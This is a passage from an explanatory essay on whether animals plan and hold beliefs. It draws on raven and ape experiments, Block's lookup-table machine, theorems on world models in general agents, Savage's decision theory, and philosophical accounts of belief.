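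A raven might still represent the future, and outcome devaluation would help test whether it does. If the raven ate the food elsewhere and fell ill after practising with the stone, Lind's learner would predict that it would pick up the stone as readily as before, because the stone's stored value would not have changed. A raven that picks up the stone because it expects that particular food should now be less likely to do so. Neither planning study included such a test, so the rats that pressed less for a devalued food provide better evidence of a belief about what an action brings.

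### Remembering a sequence and imagining one

In 2025 Lind and the linguist Anna Jon-And argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that animals can't plan by mental simulation. To imagine using a stone later, a raven would have to represent several events in the right order, and they think animals remember order too poorly for that.

According to *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025), an animal that sees a green light and then a red one seems to keep a fading trace of each. The trace of red is stronger because red came later, but the animal has no separate record that green came first. This idea comes from *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017), which analysed more than 100 experiments. Animals in such experiments typically need hundreds of trials to begin to tell a sequence AB from its reverse, BA, and even then may be right only 60–85%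 of the time.

One of Lind and Jon-And's examples is an experiment with zebra finches. The birds learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. If they had learned the rule that the first and last sounds must match, they should have responded to ABBA, but they mostly didn't. ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned to ignore, and the most recent sounds would have left the strongest memory traces.

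In *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*, Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors (2025) replied that there is overwhelming evidence that mammals and birds simulate events using a model of the world. They cite predictive maps, cognitive control and brain activity during sleep, and conclude that poor memory for sequences limits animals less than Lind and Jon-And suppose.

Their conclusion is plausible even without the brain evidence, because a planner can store single steps instead of recalling a whole series of past events. It can remember, for example, that putting a stone in the box releases food, and use the imagined result of one step to recall the next. Lind's own learner has to register the same information, since each update depends on what the animal faced, what it did and what came next. An animal that stored all three, instead of using them only to adjust a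 value, would have a simple world model. It would still need to remember which action its imagined chain began with, and it might lose track of a long chain. Poor memory for order could therefore limit how far ahead an animal plans without preventing it from planning.

The reply has since drawn a response, and researchers still disagree about how poor animals' memory for order is. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl and colleagues suggested that earlier tasks had been too arbitrary to show what animals can do. In their task, an experimenter dropped two items into an opaque tube, and the subject could get a valuable treat only if a paper ball had gone in first and the treat second. In one condition, the experimenter released the treat by turning the tube over, so the order mattered for an obvious physical reason.

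Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that none of the 47 monkeys got past training. Three of the 13 chimpanzees completed all 300 test trials without reaching the required standard, and one of them reached it after 324. People learned much faster. These results support the claim that animals are poor at remembering order, but they don't show that a chimpanzee cannot think one step ahead.

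### Could produce and does produce

Stockholm University announced Lind's simulations under the headline *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, and wrote that the study "rejects" the idea that these animals have human-like planning capacities. Lind concludes only that "one cannot rule out" associative learning as a complete explanation. The simulations show that a mechanism without foresight could produce most of the results. This refutes the claim that saving a tool requires foresight, but it doesn't show that ravens use that mechanism.

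In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) argues that the raven study doesn't demonstrate planning, and calls for experiments that explicitly test other explanations. Lind's explanation needs the same kind of test. Lind compared the learner only with a simpler associative learner, not with a planner, so the simulations can't show whether the learner or a planner better explains the ravens' behaviour.

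To compare the two fairly, researchers would first have to make the planning hypothesis as precise as Lind's model. They could simulate a raven that learns that the stone opens the box and the box holds food, and that values food less the longer it has to wait. Both models would then have to predict how often a raven takes the small piece of food, not just that it usually chooses the token.

The models should also have the same number of free parameters, settings that researchers can adjust to fit the data, because a model with more of them can often fit better even if it is wrong. Lind's learner has settings for the learning rate, the amount of exploration, the starting value of actions, the cost of acting and the value of each food, and the two studies provide only about a dozen averages to compare it with. Lind used the same settings for every simulation, which makes the match more impressive.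 But Lind also remarks that a higher cost of acting would bring the simulated apes closer to the real ones in the experiment where the apes didn't need the hook. If researchers choose the cost for that reason, they can no longer count that experiment as evidence for the model.

It would be better to fix the settings using some of the experiments and predict the others before seeing the results. *Apparent statistical inference in crows* shows how a specific prediction can favour one explanation. Crows had seemed to compare reward probabilities using a rough sense of size. If they do, they should find 10% and 20% easier to tell apart than 80% and 90%, because the ratio is larger, even though the difference is the same. The crows showed no such effect, as a reinforcement learning model predicts.

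The most useful predictions concern situations in which a planner and an associative learner would behave differently. Seed, Clayton and colleagues note in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making* that two processes which produce the same behaviour in one kind of problem typically produce different behaviour when circumstances change. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports an experiment that tests such a prediction. The crows saw which of several devices a researcher was setting up, and later chose an object to use on it. Three of the four crows changed their choice to suit the device, so they weren't just picking whichever tool had the highest value overall.

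But a learner could pass this test too if it stored a value for choosing each tool after seeing each device. To rule this out, an experimenter could let the crows learn that two devices give different foods, spoil one of the foods, and then offer both tools before the crows use either device again. A crow that represents which food each tool will get should leave the tool for the spoiled food on the tray.

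## Is there any behaviour that only an agent with a model of the world could produce?

For almost every test so far, researchers have found a mechanism simpler than planning that passes it. If an experimenter devises a harder test, a sceptic can always add a little more to the mechanism so that it passes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would give the sceptic an answer to every test.

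### A stored reply for every conversation

Block's machine holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. A person can type only finitely many different things in an hour, so a team of programmers with unlimited time could list every possible opening remark and write one sensible reply to each. They could then list everything the person might type next, write a reply to each, and continue until every conversation fills the hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far, and types the reply that comes next.

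Whatever the person types, the machine answers as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, although all it ever does is match strings of letters. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside. (*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its inner process, gives it away.)

The argument also covers movement. Suppose a robot's cameras deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each. Someone could do the same for a raven by listing what it would do after every sequence of sights and sounds it can tell apart. A machine that followed the list would behave exactly like the raven for the period the list covered.

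No behaviour over a limited period can therefore guarantee that the agent worked out what to do. One objection is that the programmers need to know how long the test will last, so a fairer test would have no fixed length. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a conversation test that lasted five hundred years.

### What the size of the table changes

Nobody could build this machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) reaches a much larger figure in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He estimates that even if the person sticks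 mostly to the 10,000 most common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn and more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ points in a tree of fifty exchanges.

Block thinks the size of the lookup table doesn't matter, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a machine that is merely conceivable can refute a definition. He is right, and the same machine also refutes the claim that behaviour guarantees an inner process. But it doesn't weaken the claim that behaviour is good evidence for one, because after an hour's conversation with a stranger, no one has a reason to suspect that the replies come from a lookup table.

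How plausible a lookup table is as an explanation of behaviour depends on how many entries the test would require. A rat with two levers and two foods needs only two, one for when it wants pellets and one for when it wants sugar water. The reward-as-cue agent that appeared to plan in the two-step task needed four. But the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of steps. If ten different things can happen at each step, a table needs 1,000 entries to cover every possible sequence of three steps, and 10²⁰ to cover every sequence of twenty.

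Someone or something also has to fill in the table. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because a sensible person is at the other end. Unlike that person, the machine's programmers never hear the questions, but McDermott argues that this difference is only a delay. An actor playing Aunt Bertha could answer live, or a crowd of actors could prepare answers to every possible next remark, so that the right one is ready when the person types. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually prepare the whole hour in advance. There is no clear point in this series at which the person stops talking to the actors. McDermott prefers to consider a table that a computer derives from a working model of a mind, and argues that such a table would have whatever beliefs the model had.

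Even someone who rejects that last step can accept that the sensible replies came from something that had information about the world. Block notes that a table could logically arise without any programmers, but nobody should expect to find one that did. If a robot uses a lookup table to find its way around a town, somebody probably had a map of the town, even if the robot doesn't have one.

### What counts as a general agent

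Artificial intelligence researchers also disagree about whether intelligent behaviour requires an inner model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world can serve as its own model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970 to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the proof shows only that a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every state could meet that condition.

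Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial theorem about world models, which they define as estimates, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem concerns agents with a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step, or eventually. An agent may also have to achieve several such goals in order, and the number of them is the *goal depth*, n.

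A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work.

The theorem doesn't require a perfect agent. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time when the best possible agent would succeed half the time. Anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, and the error is at most

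|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an action has its effect half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals up to depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With δ = 0.9, the limit on the error rises to 0.32, but it falls back to 0.1 for goals up to depth 501. An agent that is bad at very long tasks may therefore have to contain as much information as one that is excellent at shorter ones.

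Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 51 could be wrong by 0.006, six times the probability, and such an agent could treat the event as impossible.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and that the door shuts again before the next press. An experimenter gives the agent the goal of raising either a red or a blue flag and then pressing the button ten times. If it raises the red flag, the door must open at most k times, and if it raises the blue flag, the door must open more than k times. The agent therefore has to commit to one of these outcomes before it presses the button.

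| k | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Better flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The experimenter tries every k from 0 to 10 and notes the value at which the agent changes from blue to red. A perfect agent changes at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse flag if that flag offers at least half the better flag's chance of success. It could therefore change at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

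The experimenter needs to see only which flag the agent raises, not the button presses. Each press adds two goals to the sequence, one for pressing and one for the result, so ten presses and a flag make a goal of depth 21. Bets with more presses let the experimenter estimate the probability more precisely.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. The bets were simpler than those in the proof. In the door example, the agent would choose between betting that the door opens on all of r presses and betting that it stays shut on all of s presses. If the door opens 30% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 34%, and of four in a row 24%. A perfect agent would therefore bet on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. These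 two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between about 28% and 32%.

The agents had learned about their world from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. For agents with 500 steps, the average error of the estimates fell only from 0.171 with goals up to depth 10 to 0.155 with goals up to depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, deeper goals reduced it from 0.066 to 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still worked well for agents that did well on average.

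The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's explicit model from its choices alone, which is encouraging for the procedure. It is not evidence that agents come to have models when nobody builds them in, because the simulated agents were designed to build a model from their wandering and choose by planning with it. The experiment did not test whether a model-free learner could ever become good enough at these goals for the theorem to apply.

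### Goals one step away

Richens and colleagues also prove that some agents don't need a world model, however good they are. If an agent's goals must all be achieved immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on any transition probability. Suppose several buttons are equally likely to open a door. Whichever button the agent presses, its choice is perfect, whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%.

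The theorem about world models applies only when an agent has to weigh up longer sequences. Otherwise, the agent generally needs to have stored only which action is best for each goal. Similarly, when levers deliver food immediately, a rat's choice after one food is devalued shows that it has stored which lever earned which food, but doesn't show how reliable it takes either lever to be.

### Agents that cannot see everything

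The main theorem covers only worlds that have finitely many states and probabilities that never change, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two conditions.

If the agent may act at random, the estimates become less accurate, and the proof works only for failure rates below 0.5. An agent that chose its flag by tossing a coin, and then did everything right, would succeed half the time in every bet. That is at least half of what the best agent could achieve, so its failure rate would be at most 0.5, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

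The extension to agents with limited senses is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the bets require knowledge only for the choice of flag, and very little skill after the first action. An agent that wanders at random will eventually have pressed the button ten times, and there is no penalty for being slow.

But the goals concern the real state of the door, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result changes if the goals concern what the agent observes. When every state looks the same to the agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly without any information about the transition probabilities. Nobody has yet worked out in general which probabilities an agent with observable goals must have learned. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the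 theorem to animals, whose goals presumably concern things they can taste, see or feel.

### A model that nothing consults

Suppose a table listed a perfect agent's action for every goal and every history. A machine that followed the table would meet the theorem's conditions, so an observer could calculate from its choices that the door opens 70% of the time. But the machine looks up one entry at a time, and no entry contains the number 0.7. The information is there only in the sense that tree rings contain information about past summers, which a botanist can extract but the tree doesn't use.

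The theorem is therefore compatible with Block's argument that behaviour doesn't guarantee any particular inner process, because it shows only that some behaviour guarantees a certain amount of information. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. They also decline to say what the agent knows.

An agent has a representational belief about a probability only if it has a state that stands for that probability and uses the state as standing for it. It isn't enough that an observer could work out the probability. The phrase "world model" can hide this difference. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers apply the phrase to many different things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing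 a world model.

In practice, the size of the table matters again. A complete list of transition probabilities for the simulated world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. With up to five possible results at each step, ten steps can unfold in nearly ten million ways, and the table needs separate entries for every goal. An agent with limited memory that could handle many long goals would almost certainly store something more compact, and the 2,000 numbers, plus a way of combining them, are an obvious candidate. This is a good argument that capable agents use models, but it relies on limited memory, not on the theorem.

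An experimenter could look for further evidence by making the door stick, so that it opens only 40% of the time. An agent with a single stored probability can revise that number, and its choices in all the bets will then change together. A table could produce the same behaviour, because a policy can depend on what has happened so far, but it would need even more entries.

Adapting to changes can also require information that the transition probabilities leave out. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on at the same moment. An agent can pursue its goals without information about which one causes the other until someone disconnects the light. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model.

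The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. To check an agent's failure rate, an experimenter must know how often the best possible agent would succeed, and calculating that generally requires the probabilities that the agent is supposed to reveal. It would be easier to work out the estimates first and compare them with how the door behaves. If they matched for hundreds of different actions, chance would be a poor explanation, whether or not the agent met the theorem's conditions.

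### When nobody knows the goal

So far the experimenter has told the agent what to aim for and assumed that it does so. Consider two robots choosing between a bet that a door will open r times running and a bet that it will stay shut s times running. The first robot understands the bets and believes that the door opens 70% of the time, so it bets on openings when 0.7ʳ is greater than 0.3ˢ. The second believes that the door opens only 30% of the time, but its instructions swap "open" and "shut". It is therefore choosing between the door staying shut r times and opening s times, so it also compares 0.7ʳ with 0.3ˢ. The two robots always choose the same bet, although they disagree about how often the door opens.

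An experimenter who knew each robot's goal could work out its beliefs, and vice versa. Bennett makes this point about animals. The problem is worse for them because an experimenter can't give a rat a thousand different goals by instruction. The experimenter can make it hungry or thirsty, or spoil one of its foods, but has to infer what else it wants.

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) gives the example of an animal that climbs a tree. It might want warmth and think there is a fire at the top, or want food and think the treetop is edible. Bennett's two safeguards, which tie beliefs to the senses and keep basic desires fairly constant, help only when an observer applies them over many occasions. If the animal climbs trees on cold days and warm ones, whether or not it has eaten, and always just after a predator has appeared, both explanations become hard to defend.

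Variety also helps settle what the animal believes. Suppose it gives the same call after a shape in the sky, a smell, a rustle and dozens of other signs. If the only thing these signs have in common is that each is evidence of a predator, Bennett thinks we can conclude that the animal calls because it thinks a predator is near. The conclusion isn't justified if the signs share a simpler trigger, such as a faint sound that accompanies them all.

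Bennett does not claim that this method will always leave a single answer. Two somewhat different accounts of an animal's mind may fit equally well, and in such cases there may be no fact about which is correct.

### Probabilities from preferences

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to let us infer both a person's beliefs and their desires from their choices. The theorem assumes that the person ranks every possible act. An act is anything that fixes an outcome for each way the world might be. The ranking has to satisfy several conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Also, if two acts have the same outcome when it rains, that outcome must not affect which act the person prefers.

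Savage showed that a person who meets all the conditions chooses as if by assigning a probability P(s) to each state of the world s and a value U to each outcome, and ranking each act f by

EU(f) = Σ P(s)U(f(s))

The sum over all the states is called the act's expected utility. The choices determine the probabilities exactly. They also determine the values, except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

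These probabilities may not be the person's beliefs, because they depend on an assumption about the person's desires. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. Savage's method gives her a probability of one half for rain, assuming that money is worth the same to her in either weather. But perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is only a third, and money is worth twice as much to her on a wet day because she will need a taxi. Each ticket then has the same value to her, since ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1. Her choices between any other bets on the weather would also be the same on both accounts.

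Savage's formula excludes the second account by assuming that £10 has the same value to Ana in all weathers. His conditions require her to prefer more money to less whether it rains or not, and she does, but this doesn't show whether she values £10 more in the rain, or by how much. The probability of one half is unique only if we assume that she values it the same in both cases.

Inferring the right probabilities from a person's choices would not show that the person stores them, because a lookup table could contain choices that meet all of Savage's conditions. Richens and colleagues add that it may be possible to fit a world model and a set of values to an agent that acts at random. For example, if every outcome is worth the same to the agent, any action is as good as any other, whatever the agent believes. They also think Savage's conditions are too strict for most current AI systems, and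 note that an observer usually sees only which action an agent likes best, not how it ranks the others.

The procedure can recover something closer to belief if the experimenter assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real world. The procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. But this approach assumes from the start that the agent has a model, and the experimenter must still know the agent's goals.

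### Why simplicity does not choose for us

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that we can't work out an agent's beliefs and desires by choosing the simplest combination that fits its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function, which defines what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any confusions or biases belong to the planner, and so would false beliefs.

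A rat that presses a lever for pellets might want pellets and be good at getting them. It might hate pellets and have a planner that always picks the worst action by the rat's own standards. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that produces lever pressing whatever its reward function is. These three accounts can be specified in enough detail that they predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation of the rat's behaviour could show which is true.

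The descriptions of the strange rats are not much longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Suppose the true pair takes 1,000 lines. Running that planner on that reward function produces the rat's whole policy, so a few more lines are enough to specify the policy. A program for the rat that wants nothing needs only the policy and an instruction to follow it regardless of reward, so it is at most slightly longer than the true description and may be shorter. A program for the rat that hates pellets needs only the true description and two minus signs, one to reverse the rat's desires and one to reverse its choices.

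The strange rats are still less believable than the ordinary one, but the argument shows that something besides behaviour and simplicity has to count against them. Bennett tries to supply it by assuming stable desires and working senses. Experimenters rely on similar assumptions when they offer a rat its devalued food away from the lever and take its refusal to eat as a sign that it no longer wants the food. A rat with reversed desires and reversed choices would also refuse, but evolution would have had to give it two elaborate defects that cancel exactly, and we have no reason to think it did.

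## Could having a belief simply consist in behaving in certain ways?

Armstrong and Mindermann's strange rats are a problem only if there could be facts about a rat's beliefs and desires beyond the facts about what it would do. Dispositionalists doubt that there could be. If a rat seeks out pellets, eats them eagerly, works for them in every situation and feels no secret disgust, they would say that it wants pellets, however odd the mechanism behind its behaviour. They treat belief the same way.

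### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends only on surface facts, not on brain states or the low-level workings of the mind. The surface facts include what the person would do, what they would consciously feel and which conclusions they would draw. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will typically go there for a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised to find none in the fridge. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, since a believer might lie about the beer to a thirsty guest. On this view, having the belief is just having this pattern of tendencies, as being an extravert is just being inclined to act and feel as extraverts do.

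Schwitzgebel's main argument, in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), is about aliens. Suppose an alien visits Earth, says that there is beer in the fridge, goes to get one, and is surprised to find none. Schwitzgebel thinks this is enough for us to call the alien a believer, whatever its mind is like inside. If we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us and said that aliens "schmelieve", we would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common. We would use that word for new acquaintances too, since we don't know how their minds work either, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word.

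This is persuasive about everyday speech, where we mostly want to know what people will do and feel, but less so about science, because a scientist might also want to know why the alien and the human behave alike.

On this account, an experimenter can only sample the pattern, and an animal with only part of it is an in-between case. Schwitzgebel thinks that a creature with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer. He therefore introduces the term "belief*" for having the right behavioural pattern, whether or not the creature is conscious. A strict behaviourist would say that belief itself consists in behaving in certain ways, but Schwitzgebel says this only of belief*.

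The account has more trouble explaining how beliefs cause things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, point out that a glass doesn't break from fragility alone, because something has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to fetch beer doesn't make anyone fetch it until a mental event triggers the disposition, and they think that event is the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel answers that we can properly say the glass broke because it was fragile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that such explanations are useful but also want to know the mechanism.

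They cite a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s. People who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. They think the second group stored the instruction with its two negations, so when these people saw a spade, they had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they could place it. A dispositionalist can say that these people were disposed to sort slowly, but can't explain why.

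The card experiment is good evidence that people store instructions in a particular form. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because he allows that stored representations may produce the dispositions and denies only that the belief is the representation. The evidence is about human minds, so it leaves open whether an alien with a different mind could believe the same thing.

### Belief as the best interpretation

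Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but they ask how well attributing beliefs and desires to an agent explains it. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, we assume that the agent is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this view, if this method predicts the agent's behaviour well enough, the agent has those beliefs.

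Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by cutting the chair open, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. To explain how such things can be real, he uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture of five black squares with a few stray dots can be sent in fewer bits by describing the squares and listing the exceptions, but a picture of random dots has no shorter description. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

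Suppose an animal goes straight to whichever of ten foods it is hungry for, from any of ten starting places. A list of what it does has 100 entries, one for each combination of starting place and food. An observer who credits it with beliefs about where the foods are can describe the same behaviour with only ten locations and the rule that it goes to the food it wants. But for a thermostat, "it thinks the room is cold and wants it warm" is no shorter than "it switches the heating on when the room is cold".

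Critics often fault Dennett for his willingness to take the intentional stance towards thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett's remedy is to allow talk of beliefs only when it unites episodes of behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. This seems right, and experimenters can test for it by changing an animal's needs and surroundings in many ways and seeing whether they can still predict what it does by attributing the same few beliefs to it.

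Block's machine, which holds a stored reply for every conversation, is a harder case. Its replies fit the beliefs of a sensible person, so an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to say that it has those beliefs. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, dismisses such worries as "overwrought" and irrelevant to biology. She argues that an accurate account of an animal's reasons need not match the layout of its brain, which could be too tangled to read and still reliably produce rational behaviour. This is a good defence of interpreting animals, but anyone who is sure that Block's machine would believe nothing, if someone could build it, has a reason to reject interpretationism.

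### Does belief need language?

The philosopher Donald Davidson also thought that an agent has the beliefs that a good interpretation attributes to it, but he concluded that animals have none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main argument was that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language.

If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised. Davidson thought that surprise involves realising that what you believed was false, so only a creature with the concept of a false belief can be surprised. He also thought that every believer must be capable of surprise. To understand that a belief can be false, you need the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Davidson suggested that we can get this idea only by comparing our beliefs with other people's, and that we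 need speech to find out what theirs are.

If he was right, experiments with levers and mazes can't show that an animal believes anything. Only conversation could.

The first step is the weaker one. The philosopher Peter Carruthers replies that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". The mechanism can then raise the creature's alertness and direct its attention to the pocket. It has to register the content of the creature's belief, but it doesn't have to represent the fact that the creature has that belief. Tolman's rats, which slowed down after finding sunflower seeds instead of bran mash, could have been surprised in this way.

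The second step also has a gap. According to the philosopher Robert Lurz, Davidson's arguments show at most that we are not justified in attributing beliefs to a creature that can't speak. An animal might still attribute beliefs to another animal, justifiably or not, and so compare them with its own.

*Animal Belief* (2000) finds Davidson's argument inadequate but reaches the same conclusion in another way. It argues that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that this requires language. But an animal that finds its food gone can stop looking there without considering whether its beliefs or the world changed. So Carruthers's reply seems to work here too.

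### Belief as a stored representation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that we think in an inner language. On his view, someone who believes that tigers have stripes has an inner sentence with that meaning, and the sentence plays the role of a belief. In someone who merely hopes that tigers have stripes, the same sentence plays a different role. Philosophers often picture this as a "belief box" and other boxes that can hold the same sentences, although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum stress that the boxes stand for roles, not places in the brain.

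The view explains why people who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually also think that the mouse sees the tiger. The two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. This also makes the view's standard for belief hard to meet. If a dog has beliefs of this kind and can think that it is chasing a cat, it should also be able to think that a cat is chasing it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp doubts that many animals have thoughts with this much structure.

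Dretske instead required a belief to cause behaviour *because of* what it indicates. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch breaks it, whatever the words mean. Similarly, a brain state might carry information and cause a movement without the information having anything to do with the movement. Learning can connect the two. If a state came to control a rat's pressing because it indicated that pressing would bring food, what it indicates helps to explain why the rat presses now. To check whether this happened, an experimenter needs to know how the rat was trained as well as what it does.

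Representationalism has trouble with beliefs that nobody seems to have stored. If you believe that there are eight planets, do you also believe that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127? It also has trouble with people who seem partly to believe something. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a driver who reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, sets off towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only on arriving. It is hard to say what the driver believed on the way. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists treat a cartoon sketch of the mind as the real thing.

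Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could answer such questions. If you have stored the belief that there are eight planets but have to infer that there are fewer than 127, you should take longer to confirm the inferred belief. On their view, the driver had stored the news about the bridge but failed to retrieve it, and our beliefs sit in several separate stores, whose contents can contradict each other. They admit that reaction times are an imperfect guide, since you might take longer to remember an old password than to infer that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

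They also argue that beliefs change in ways that common sense would not predict. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people the extremely boring task of turning knobs, then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. Some received $20 for this lie and others $1. Afterwards, those who received $1 said they had liked the task more than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 felt uncomfortable because they thought of themselves as honest, and relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

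If this explanation is correct, beliefs interact without people noticing, which is easier to understand if beliefs are inner states. The explanation doesn't show that these states resemble sentences. The evidence for it is also behaviour, namely what people said about the knobs.

### What a state must do besides cause behaviour

Not every inner state that causes behaviour is a belief. Some philosophers also require that a belief be separable from any particular action. Simple states that describe the world and direct the animal at once fail this condition. The philosopher Ruth Millikan named them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

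Starzak and Newen give the example of a small shorebird, the piping plover. When a predator walks towards its nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then takes off. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, so the behaviour isn't completely rigid, but this learning affects only what sets off the display. When a plover with a nest nearby recognises something as a predator on foot, its only response is the display. Its inner state amounts to both "there is a predator" and "do the broken-wing display". By contrast, if Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer.

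The philosopher William Ramsey added that a representation has to serve the system as a stand-in. It isn't enough for a state to respond reliably to something and pass the effect on, as the metal strip in a thermostat does. By contrast, a desert ant that can't see its nest uses a running total of its outward journey in place of the nest to work out which way to run. Scientists use models in a similar way. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, describes how they study a model when the real thing is too big, distant or complex, and use it to draw conclusions about the real thing.

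Beliefs also have to combine with other information. The commuter, for example, combined a belief about the route to the office with the news that the bridge had closed. The ant's running total combines with little other information, because it records only one place.

### Four criteria and a rat in a maze

Starzak and Newen turned similar conditions into criteria that researchers can test. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists four:

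1. The animal has information about the world.
2. It can use the same information for different behaviours, depending on what it wants.
3. The information has parts that the animal can process separately.
4. The animal can recombine those parts in new ways and act on the result.

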